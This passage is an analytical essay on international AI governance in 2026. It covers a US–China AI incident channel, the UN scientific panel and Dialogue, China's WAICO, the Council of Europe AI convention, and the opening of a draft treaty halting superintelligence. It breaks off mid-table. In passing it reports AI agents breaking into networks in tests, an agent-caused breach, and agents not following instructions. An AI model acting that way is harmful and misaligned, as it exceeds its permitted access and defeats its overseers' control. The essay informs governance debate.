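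Before the Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972, American and Soviet warships had been shadowing each other at close range, and some had collided. The agreement required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations, not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at its ships, and to signal their intentions. The navies gave notice of dangerous exercises, reported collisions through their attachés and met every year to review complaints. By one often-cited American count, serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 by the early 1980s, though better relations in the 1970s may explain some of that fall.

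The agreement lasted because the same behaviour was damaging both navies' ships and occasionally killing their sailors, and because officers who understood the problem discussed it in private. It also did not restrict the larger rivalry, since neither navy had to sail fewer ships or stop following the other.

AI lacks some of these advantages. An admiral could order a captain to keep his distance, but private companies run most frontier models, and the US government may learn of an accident only if the company involved reports it. China has more power to demand information from its companies, but once a company publishes a model's weights, neither it nor the government can see who is running the model.

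Warships fly flags, and the Soviet Union could recognise an American aircraft and ask Washington what it was doing. An AI agent can be harder to link to a government. It can work from rented servers in a third country, and a criminal in Europe can run a Chinese open-weight model on American chips. If an agent built on that model attacked a bank in New York, China might have nothing to report, and the United States might not believe that.

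Speed is another difference. In the British test of December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to take over a simulated company network. GCSP's essay proposes that developers report critical incidents within about 72 hours. In that time, one such agent could take over four networks in succession at that pace, and many copies could work at once. That deadline would help governments learn from an accident, but stopping one in progress would require the company to alert its government within an hour or so, perhaps automatically. The government would also need permission to pass on the warning before it knew all the facts.

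Beijing has tended to withhold communication with Washington when relations are bad, which is when a hotline is most needed. In August 2022, China suspended several military channels after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An AI channel would be more reliable if both governments agreed not to close it over political disputes.

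### The rivalry around the talks

On 22 September, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, before receiving Xi at the White House, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", claimed that China agreed, and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department. Roytburg reported that Xi then stood beside Trump and spoke of keeping AI "always under human control".

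Xi's phrase sets no testable limit, although it sounds more demanding than Trump's. A developer can claim that a model is under human control because an employee can switch it off, even if nobody is watching when the model breaks into a government server. The phrase also requires no concession from China, which can appear responsible to other governments without saying what it would stop its own companies from building.

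American export controls on chips are the other limit on the talks. According to Roytburg, loosening them was among Xi's main aims in September, but Greer excluded them from the New York talks. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in foreign data centres. AsiaOne reported that after the Shenzhen meeting Bessent, who had led the American side of the safety talks, spoke in favour of the tighter limits.

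Keeping chip export controls out of the safety talks has some advantages. If the talks included chips, China could refuse to report an accident until it got better hardware, and American officials who feared losing the controls would try to stop the talks. But the separation also gives China less to gain. An incident channel protects both countries about equally, while a commitment to test or delay models would be a greater burden on the country that is behind, and the United States has so far offered nothing in return.

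Bessent still treats China as a rival in AI. *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that in early September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. In a speech on 10 November, he said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, but that both sides should "harbor no illusions" about their differences (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After Shenzhen, he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

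### Useful talks or cover for delay

The case for talking under these conditions is that rivals have the most to misunderstand about each other. GCSP's essay argues that states seldom begin with a comprehensive regime for a new technology, and instead start with narrow steps to reduce risk and build from there, as they did in civil aviation and nuclear safety. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the September emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability outlast the two leaders' friendship. Those contacts matter because Trump's assurance to Xi in Shenzhen, that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", applies only while both men are in office.

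Talks can also substitute for action. A government asked why it has not limited frontier AI can reply that it is in dialogue, and the dialogue can go on for years. About 28 months passed between the Geneva and New York talks. If AI supercomputers kept doubling in performance every nine months, as they had up to early 2025, they became more than eight times as powerful in that time, while the two governments agreed on one sentence about nuclear weapons. Trump's wish to leave AI where it is gives some support to the suspicion that talks are replacing action. So does *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington. It concluded after the Beijing summit that future engagement would manage tensions and leave the core conflicts unresolved.

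But the delay argument holds only if the talks are holding up something better. A binding deal was not close in September, and Trump opposed federal limits on AI before the dialogue existed. The channel looks more like a small gain than an obstacle. The risk of delay is greater elsewhere, for instance if other governments postpone their own rules because they expect Washington and Beijing to settle the matter.

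The order of steps is also open to question. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Security Council in September that countries should start with agreements everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then develop ways to verify them, and then build a global alert system. The United States and China have started with alerts, which is easier because neither has to give anything up. But the first serious alert may arrive before they have agreed on what counts as wrongdoing.

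Progress would be fairly easy to recognise. The governments could name the offices at each end of the channel, send regular test messages and rehearse their response to an invented accident, none of which would reveal a secret or slow a company down. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group said in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) that farm trade was a simpler place to build trust than AI or chips. Within AI, testing an alert line may be a similarly simple place to start.

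Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Their unfinished business includes tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027. AsiaOne's report on the issues awaiting them in Miami lists both, but nothing on AI.

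## The United Nations panel and dialogue and China's World AI Cooperation Organization

The talks between Washington and Beijing leave out the other 191 members of the United Nations. Most of those countries use frontier models but have no company that could train one. The United Nations scientific panel cites a count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the main international discussions on governing AI. The United Nations now offers them the panel and an annual dialogue, and China has founded a separate organisation based in Shanghai.

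### What resolution 79/325 created

In September 2024, world leaders agreed to create the panel and the dialogue as part of the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital policy. Governments took another 11 months to settle how the two would work. The UN General Assembly adopted the resulting resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), without a vote on 26 August 2025.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call for candidates, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. The United States and China therefore have two members each, a tenth of the panel, although together they have 90% of the known AI supercomputing power. The panel must publish an annual report that is "policy-relevant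 but non-prescriptive".

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments, companies, scientists and civil society groups for up to two days a year. All 193 UN member states can attend. The two chairs write a summary, and governments do not negotiate a text. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue may deal with military AI, so neither could discuss the understanding on military decisions that Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting.

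The resolution provided no new money from the regular UN budget, so both bodies rely on existing staff and voluntary contributions. The Assembly can decide whether to continue them when it reviews the Compact during the session that opens in September 2027.

The United States let the resolution pass, but in February 2026 it voted against appointing the panel's members. Only Paraguay voted with it, while 117 countries voted in favour.

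### The panel's first findings

The panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. Its main finding is that AI abilities are improving faster than anyone can measure or govern them. The report cites a study which found that the length of software tasks leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months, a pace that makes the tasks three to eight times as long after a year. An annual report will therefore often describe weaker systems than the ones its readers are using.

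The panel calls the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. The panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes do not. It also found that government experts mostly see only the test data that developers choose to share.

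Some findings concern harms that get little attention in Washington or Beijing. Machine translation of Tigrinya, a language with 7 to 9 million speakers in Eritrea and Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A developer that tested its model only in English would miss the mistake.

In its report, the panel could not say how much AI increases the risk that someone will deliberately cause a pandemic. It also counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI and found little evidence on whether they work.

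The panel's co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend any policy. According to Tanner and colleagues, they argued that recommendations would politicise the panel's evidence. Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, reports that they see the panel's report as a common baseline for all governments. Rival governments may find a report without recommendations easier to accept, but a government that wants to slow AI down and one that wants faster adoption can both quote it to support their positions.

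A shared report can encourage mutual restraint, as in the two-country example, only if both governments trust the people who wrote it.

### The dispute over independence

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel has not yet shown why governments and the public should trust it. They object that outsiders cannot check the panel for bias, though they do not accuse it of any. The panel's report lists Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as supporters but does not state how much each gave or on what conditions. The resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest but does not require anyone to publish the disclosures. By comparison, the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database.

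Tucker and colleagues also object to how the panel handled disagreement. The panel's mandate includes documenting where scientists disagree, but its report presents a "broad consensus" and adds that no member has to endorse every point. Forty experts from 37 countries very probably disagree about questions such as how likely people are to lose control of AI, but the report doesn't describe how their views differ or why.

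Another criticism is that the panel warns against relying on developers' own tests but then uses them as evidence of what AI can do. The criticism is fair, but the problem is hard to fix because few outsiders have enough access to produce better evidence. The report has long passages on jobs, languages, discrimination and child safety, so critics are less convincing when they say it covers the everyday harms of existing systems much less thoroughly than catastrophic risk.

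Before the panel was created, governments disagreed about how independent it should be. Developing countries wanted governments to help guide the panel and wanted more say in nominating its experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. A panel that answers to governments may soften its findings to suit them, but independent scientists may mostly reflect the views of the few countries where most AI research takes place. The Manushya Foundation, a human rights group, considers the panel itself redundant because two UN agencies, UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), already cover the same issues.

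### The climate panel and the International AI Safety Report

The usual model for a body like this is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate science for governments since 1988. AI also has an assessment that predates the UN panel, the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the Bletchley summit. Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contribute. Its first full edition came out in January 2025 and its second in February 2026, with two short updates in between.

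| | UN panel on AI | *International AI Safety Report* | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the authors | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The chair, whom the British government appointed, and his team | A bureau of scientists elected by governments, mostly from government nominations |
| Who approves the text | The panel | The chair and writers, after comments from governments' advisers | Governments, line by line for the summary |
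| Time between full reports | One year | About one year | Six to seven years |

Governments' approval gives the IPCC unusual authority. In 2021 they approved a sentence calling human influence on the climate "unequivocal", and a government that has accepted it can't easily dismiss it as the opinion of activists. But approval also gives each government a chance to remove what it dislikes. Charts that grouped countries' emissions by income stayed in the full 2014 report, but governments cut them from its summary.

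The IPCC's pace would not suit AI. If the length of tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every seven months, it would grow more than a thousandfold in six years. The UN panel wrote its first report in about three months, holding one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. Working this quickly meant less outside review. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that the IPCC's long cycles allow extensive checking of drafts.

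The UN panel and the *International AI Safety Report* reach similar conclusions, but this is weaker confirmation than it appears, because Bengio leads both projects and the UN report repeatedly cites the other one. Participants in a policy discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues thought the two had helped different forums agree about the risks. The UN panel mainly adds political legitimacy. Its members include scientists from China, Russia, Iran and eight African countries, and a government that voted for them has less reason to call their findings Western propaganda.

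### Geneva, July 2026

The first Global Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July. More than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. With six hours of speaking time a day, each delegation would have had less than four and a half minutes, even if no one else had spoken.

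Secretary-General António Guterres opened the meeting by warning that "an experiment is being run on our own societies" without a plan or consent (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). He proposed a pledge on child safety and called for all AI data centres to use renewable energy by 2030.

The session's formal product was the chairs' summary, which describes four areas of "emerging convergence". The first, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, is that AI holds promise for development but also has wide-ranging social, economic and ethical implications. The second is that persistent gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries benefit. Hardly any government would dispute either point, and neither commits anyone to act.

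In the consultation before the meeting, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions over six months. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, infrastructure and institutions) first. Most other groups ranked safety first.

This does not necessarily mean governments care less about safety. A country with no data centres and few AI engineers may see missing out on AI as the more immediate danger. It also can't do much about safety until it has people who can test a model or investigate an incident. But "capacity" can mean very different things. Training ten evaluators would make Togo better able to judge a foreign model, whereas spending the same money on chips would give it more computing power but might not make it any safer.

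The United States took part, but its presence was modest for the country with most of the world's frontier developers. It sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. The European Union's representative, Roberto Viola, asked for a credible scientific baseline and warned of a race to the bottom. Eleven weeks later, Trump attacked "globalist" control of AI at the General Assembly.

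### Guterres's one-year deadline

On 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres urged governments to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. He also asked for credible ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). In September, a group of national leaders had called for a new institution.

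Guterres suggested that countries start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that AI companies must also be held accountable. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) quotes his comparison with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which people trust "because we acted to hold their makers to account". He did not specify what form the oversight body should take. An agency with inspectors, as in the nuclear field, is one possibility.

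The deadline is very ambitious. Governments took 11 months just to agree on the rules for a panel that can't make recommendations and a dialogue in which they can't negotiate. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor would have to complete the work.

The second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, falls about halfway through the year he set. Its chairs have a task that those in Geneva did not, which is to consult governments and agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance, as the resolution requires. These understandings would not be a framework or bind anyone, but this is the only point in the process where governments are supposed to agree on something, and it will test whether they could go further.

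### China's organisation in Shanghai

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. President Xi promoted it that autumn at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, where the United States skipped the leaders' session. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. Guterres attended the ceremony, so he evidently did not regard WAICO as a threat to the United Nations.

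The first signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, as well as 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. The Asian signatories included Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan. Two weeks later, eight more countries signed, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026): Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By November WAICO had 38 founding members, about a fifth of the UN's membership. No G7 country had joined, and China was the only member with frontier developers.

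The agreement is a treaty, so it has a stronger legal form than a General Assembly resolution. China was the first country to ratify it, in early November, when the organisation was not yet operating. *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesman who promised to get the organisation running and to focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the global South.

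Under the treaty, WAICO is to promote cooperation and governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair" and develops in a healthy and orderly way. But neither Xinhua nor China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) mentions any test, limit or reporting duty for developers, or describes the organisation's organs, voting rules or budget. China has mostly promoted WAICO as a way to widen access to AI. Its foreign ministry said earlier that the aims were to spread the benefits of AI, narrow the gap between countries and ensure that people use AI for good.

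Chinese commentators present this as a correction to an unfair system. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily (经济日报), says AI governance is fragmented, lags behind the technology and seriously under-represents developing countries. The UN panel makes much the same points, so the criticism is not just propaganda. It is less clear that a Chinese-led organisation would solve these problems, since a country that switched from American to Chinese models would still depend on a foreign supplier.

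Some participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise said WAICO was more about appearances than clear commitments. They also noted that China has so far built capacity abroad more through open-weight models than through diplomacy. A health ministry in Tanzania that runs such a model on its own servers also becomes responsible for its safety. WAICO could help by training officials to test and monitor these models, which would support both access and safety. Their other complaint, that few African countries took part, looks weaker now that Sudan, Tanzania and Togo have brought the number to at least 13.

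### What universal membership buys, and what it costs

The main argument for working through the United Nations is legitimacy. In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Camelli and de Mooij (2026) accept that the G7 and the OECD can move faster on technical standards, but argue that only the UN can bring together everyone who regulates AI with the companies that build it and the communities it affects. They want the Dialogue to produce a roadmap with negotiated annexes, including a common framework for evaluating frontier models.

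Universal membership lets countries that bear the risks of frontier AI without building it say what they fear and see the same evidence as everyone else. Barbados alone has little influence over OpenAI, but it belongs to a bloc of 134 developing countries with more than two thirds of the votes in the General Assembly. Oweke, who has negotiated for that bloc, believes in *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* that the UN could at least broker agreements on AI in fields such as health and food security, and might eventually help spread enforceable law. He expects putting principles into practice to be much harder than writing them.

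One reason is that consensus gets harder as the number of governments grows. If each government independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text, ten governments would all accept it about 90% of the time, but 193 would all accept it only about 14% of the time. Real governments bargain and follow their allies, so the odds are not this bad. But they usually improve the odds by weakening the text until nobody objects, which may explain why the points of convergence in Geneva were so bland.

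The General Assembly can avoid this problem by voting, as it did on the panel's members. But its resolutions on AI do not bind any state, however that state votes. The United States lost the vote on members by 117 to 2 but took on no new obligations. A majority of countries could endorse Guterres's framework without changing what any developer in San Francisco or Hangzhou is allowed to do.

A universal body is well suited to producing shared evidence and common definitions, which lose much of their value if a major country rejects them, but it can't easily impose limits on the few companies developing frontier AI because it needs their home governments to enforce those limits. For example, nothing in resolution 79/325 would have made OpenAI tell Australia about the Medicare breach sooner.

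### Whether rival organisations will divide the rules

The United States has its own grouping, Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 and which concerns supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. By the end of June 2026 it had 24 signatories, including Germany and the Netherlands. Its declaration is non-binding. Some participants in the discussion questioned what it had to offer. Several also worried that Pax Silica and WAICO together would encourage people to see AI governance as a contest between two blocs.

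So far, countries don't have to choose between US-led and Chinese-led initiatives, and a small country can accept American chips, Chinese open-weight models and UN advice at the same time. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement in July. Brazil and Indonesia also signed the WAICO agreement. Since November, both have been on the US list of countries that need licences for advanced chips, which gives them another reason to keep on good terms with a second supplier.

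Neither organisation has made rules for frontier developers, so developers don't yet face two different sets. That could change if the organisations began to endorse technical standards. If WAICO's members adopted a Chinese test for AI agents and the countries in the network of testing institutes adopted another, a Jakarta company selling hospital software in both groups of countries would have to pass both tests.

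The United Nations is the obvious place to prevent this, since China and the United States both belong to it. One participant in the discussion said its most plausible role was to coordinate existing bodies instead of creating new frameworks. The participants agreed that American engagement would make progress more likely in any such forum. The consultations before the May 2027 session could start with a common definition of an AI incident, which the United States and China also need for their own channel.

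## The Council of Europe's AI convention

Unlike General Assembly resolutions on AI, a treaty can bind governments. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe opened for signature on 5 September 2024, is the first treaty to set general legal duties on AI. It is meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States, Britain and the European Union were among the ten signatories on the first day. Because the signatories have very different views on regulation, the treaty is good evidence of what such governments will accept in a binding text. More than two years after it opened for signature, it is still not in force.

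The Council of Europe is older than the EU and separate from it. European governments founded it in 1949 to protect human rights and democracy, and its best-known body is the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. Its 46 members include all 27 EU countries, as well as Britain, Norway, Switzerland, Turkey and Ukraine. It drafts treaties, and each government decides which ones to join. Unlike the EU, it cannot pass laws for its members.

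### What the treaty asks of governments

Article 4 of the convention (Council of Europe, 2024) requires each party to "adopt or maintain" measures that keep AI consistent with its human rights obligations. Article 5 requires similar measures to protect democratic institutions and the courts. Articles 7 to 13 add principles such as privacy, equality, transparency and reliability. The word "maintain" allows a government that considers its existing laws good enough to leave them as they are.

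The treaty is most specific about decisions that affect individuals. If an authority uses AI to refuse someone a benefit, for example, Article 14 requires the state to make sure the person can get enough information to contest the decision and can complain to a competent body.

Article 16, on risk, comes closest to addressing frontier AI safety. Each party must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout an AI system's life. The measures must include testing before first use "where appropriate". The article sets no compute or capability threshold and does not specify which tests to use or what counts as passing. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid could fall under it because people might die, but the treaty does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

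The same article requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government that makes this assessment and bans nothing has complied. Because the provision concerns uses of AI, it is also a poor basis for stopping a company from training a model.

Article 3 leaves out three areas to different degrees:

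- National defence is outside the treaty altogether.
- Parties need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law.
- Research and development on systems not yet available for use is exempt, unless testing "or similar activities" could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The treaty's exception for risky testing is broader than it looks. The Medicare breach happened during training, and a similar intrusion could easily expose private medical data. A lawyer could argue that the treaty covers such an accident, whereas the EU's AI Act is less clear about whether it covers models that never reached the market.

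Each government is mostly responsible for checking its own compliance with the convention. Under Article 26, a party must set up or designate an independent body with enough power and expertise to oversee compliance at home. Each party must also report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that. The conference can discuss problems and make recommendations, but it has no inspectors and cannot impose penalties. If two parties disagree about what the treaty requires, they must try to settle the dispute through negotiation or other peaceful means under Article 29.

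### How negotiators traded scope for members

Work on the treaty began in 2019 with a feasibility study, and a new committee started drafting in 2022. Besides the EU, the Council of Europe lists 11 participants from outside its membership: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. China did not take part. Civil society groups, companies and academics sent 68 representatives, and Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)* lists Human Rights Watch and the International Chamber of Commerce among the observers. But from early 2023 government delegates did the drafting in closed sessions, reportedly because the United States did not want to reveal its negotiating positions to outsiders.

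The main dispute was over whether the treaty should cover private companies. An early draft applied equally to public bodies and companies. The United States, with support from several allies, wanted the treaty to cover only public bodies unless a country chose to include companies, while the European Commission wanted companies covered. Negotiators settled the question only in March 2024, at the end of a third and final reading based on the draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published in December 2023.

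Under their compromise, each party must apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, it must "address" the risks, either by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, records three such declarations. Norway and the EU will apply the treaty's obligations to companies, the EU through its AI Act, and Ukraine will take other measures.

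The United States has not made a declaration and does not have to until it ratifies. It could then plausibly cite its voluntary testing scheme as an appropriate measure. Article 33 also lets a federal state limit its obligations on matters that fall to its constituent states, which suits the United States and Canada. The treaty allows no other reservations. Negotiators could be this strict because the text already gave governments so much discretion.

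The concession led the country with most of the world's frontier developers to sign the convention. Signing is a fairly small commitment, since it obliges a government only not to defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify.

### Two of the five ratifications

Once the treaty has five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states, it enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026. Bosnia and Herzegovina followed on 28 October, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026), a monthly list from its treaty office. The Council of Europe had recorded no others by 26 November.

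| Group | Signed | Ratified |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes | May 2026 |
| 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU | 15, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine | Bosnia and Herzegovina |
| States outside the Council of Europe | Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay | None |

The EU's ratification counts towards the five the treaty needs, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe member states, because the EU is not a member state. The Council of the European Union, where EU governments vote on laws, found in *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) that the treaty overlaps so heavily with EU law that only the Union should join, not its 27 countries individually. The three must therefore come from the Council of Europe's other 19 members, one of which, Bosnia, has ratified. If two more of them and any one other signatory ratified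 before the end of December, the treaty would take effect on 1 April 2027.

On that timeline, the AI treaty would not be unusually slow to take effect. The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, which has the same rule for entry into force, took almost exactly as long. It opened for signature in November 2001 and took effect about 31 months later, in July 2004. It now has some 80 parties, including the United States, which joined almost five years after signing.

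American ratification of the convention looks much less likely for now. The Biden administration signed it, but President Trump rejects international control of AI. If he did submit it as a treaty, two thirds of the Senate would have to approve it.

China cannot sign the convention because only Council of Europe members, the EU and states that took part in the negotiations may do so. Once the treaty is in force, the Council can invite other states to join, but only if every party agrees, so a single party could keep China out. This rule protects a group of countries with similar values, which makes sense for a human rights treaty but is a serious handicap for one meant to cover frontier developers.

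The European Parliament consented to the treaty by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). EU ratification changes little inside the EU and gives companies there no new duties, because the Council of the European Union decided to implement the treaty "exclusively" through the AI Act and other EU law.

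The EU may have more influence on how the treaty develops. It will ask for 27 votes in the conference of the parties. If all 21 signatories ratified and the other 20 had one vote each, the EU would hold 27 of 47 votes, or 57%. The parties must adopt the voting rules by consensus, so any party could block this. The EU has also told the Commission, which will represent it, not to discuss national security there, so the EU would stay out of any discussion about revisiting the treaty's national security exclusion.

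### A cyberattack on hospitals

If a British company trained and released a frontier model, and criminals used it a month later to shut down hospitals in Brazil, the treaty would currently give Brazil nothing, because Britain has only signed it and it is not in force. The table covers the case in which the treaty is in force and Britain has ratified it.

| Provision | Effect in this case |
|---|---|
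| Article 16, risk | Britain must have measures to assess and reduce risks of this kind, but it chooses them and decides when testing before release is appropriate |
| Article 9, accountability | Britain must have some way to hold people responsible for harm to human rights |
| Article 14, remedies | Brazilian patients would probably get little, since a state mostly owes human rights remedies to people on its territory or under its control |
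| Article 25, information | Britain must share useful information with other parties "as appropriate", and the treaty only encourages it to involve countries such as Brazil |
| Article 29, disputes | Brazil is not a party and cannot use it |

The company itself has no obligations under the treaty. Its duties depend on British law, and Britain could meet its own obligation with fairly light rules, particularly if it chose "other appropriate measures" for companies. No provision would have required Britain to limit the model's hacking ability, delay its release or warn Brazil about it.

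The treaty would cover even less if the attackers worked for a state. A British intelligence agency could rely on the national security exclusion, and the armed forces could rely on the defence exclusion. Other international law would still apply to both, but the convention would not add any obligations.

Brazil would get more help from the cybercrime convention, to which Britain also belongs. It requires parties to make hacking a crime and to help one another preserve and collect electronic evidence, so Brazilian police could ask Britain to secure the company's records before someone deleted them. But the cybercrime convention deals with the people who carry out an attack, and neither treaty would help much against an agent that attacks a hospital without anyone intending it.

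### Whether a weak treaty can grow stronger

Critics made most of these points before the text was final. In early 2024 a large group of civil society organisations and academics urged negotiators to cover companies on the same terms as public bodies and to drop the blanket exemptions for security and defence. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, warned that the treaty's general and largely declarative provisions would lead countries to apply it differently. GZERO Media put "binding" in quotation marks in its headline, *Europe adopts first “binding” treaty on AI*.

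The criticism is persuasive about frontier AI, but less so about countries with no general AI law, such as Bosnia, where an effective right to contest automated decisions could be a real change. The European Court of Human Rights also sometimes draws on other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights, so the AI convention could influence judgments that bind all 46 members. It would have no such influence in the United States.

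Defenders see the treaty as a first step. It is a framework convention, which means governments agree on general aims and a forum for meeting, and leave demanding rules to later agreements called protocols. The preamble provides for "further instruments" on specific issues. Each protocol is a separate treaty, so governments that want stricter rules can adopt them without persuading the rest.

Protection of the ozone layer is the best example of this method's success. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed governments to research and cooperation but did not limit any chemical. Two and a half years later, the Montreal Protocol required them to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying gases, and in 1990 they agreed to phase those gases out. Human rights law has developed in the same way, but more slowly. The European Convention on Human Rights allowed the death penalty in 1950, and later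 protocols abolished it in peacetime in 1983 and in wartime in 2002.

Climate change is a counterexample. Governments signed a framework convention in 1992 and added the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, but the United States never ratified the protocol, and it set no emissions limits for China. Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half since 1992.

The ozone treaties had advantages that the AI convention lacks. A handful of companies made most of the ozone-depleting gases and could develop substitutes, and the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Its parties can also tighten existing limits by a two-thirds vote that binds all of them. Under Article 28 of the AI convention, an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it, so amending it will get harder as more countries join.

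Protocols avoid that problem but can take a long time. The cybercrime convention's second protocol, on electronic evidence, opened for signature in 2022, and the Council of Europe recorded Hungary's ratification only in February 2026. Even the two and a half years between the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol would be long for AI. If the length of the software tasks that leading systems can complete kept doubling every seven months, the slower rate in the United Nations panel's report, it would grow about 20-fold in that time.

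A modest protocol might still be worthwhile. Under Article 25, parties are already supposed to share information about AI risks, including those that arise in research and in private companies. A protocol could turn this into a duty to warn an affected country within a fixed number of hours. Britain, Norway and the EU could agree on one without waiting for the United States. But it would have helped Australia in June only if the United States had joined and required OpenAI to report the breach in time.

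## Proposed treaties to limit or halt frontier AI development

The Council of Europe's convention lets each government decide how powerful a model its companies may train. Several groups of researchers have drafted agreements that would remove that choice by capping training or halting it for years. The United States and China are not negotiating any of these agreements, and the incident channel they agreed on in September 2026 would not limit any models.

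The most detailed draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit known for arguing that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. It includes a commentary on each article. Scher and colleagues' case does not require readers to share MIRI's certainty. They point out that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%, and that governments tightly control nuclear power and other industries over far smaller risks.

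### Training limits and registered chips

Article I commits each party not to develop superintelligence and to stop anyone on its territory from doing so. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody can tell before training whether a model will be that capable, the later articles limit things that governments can measure, starting with compute.

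| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
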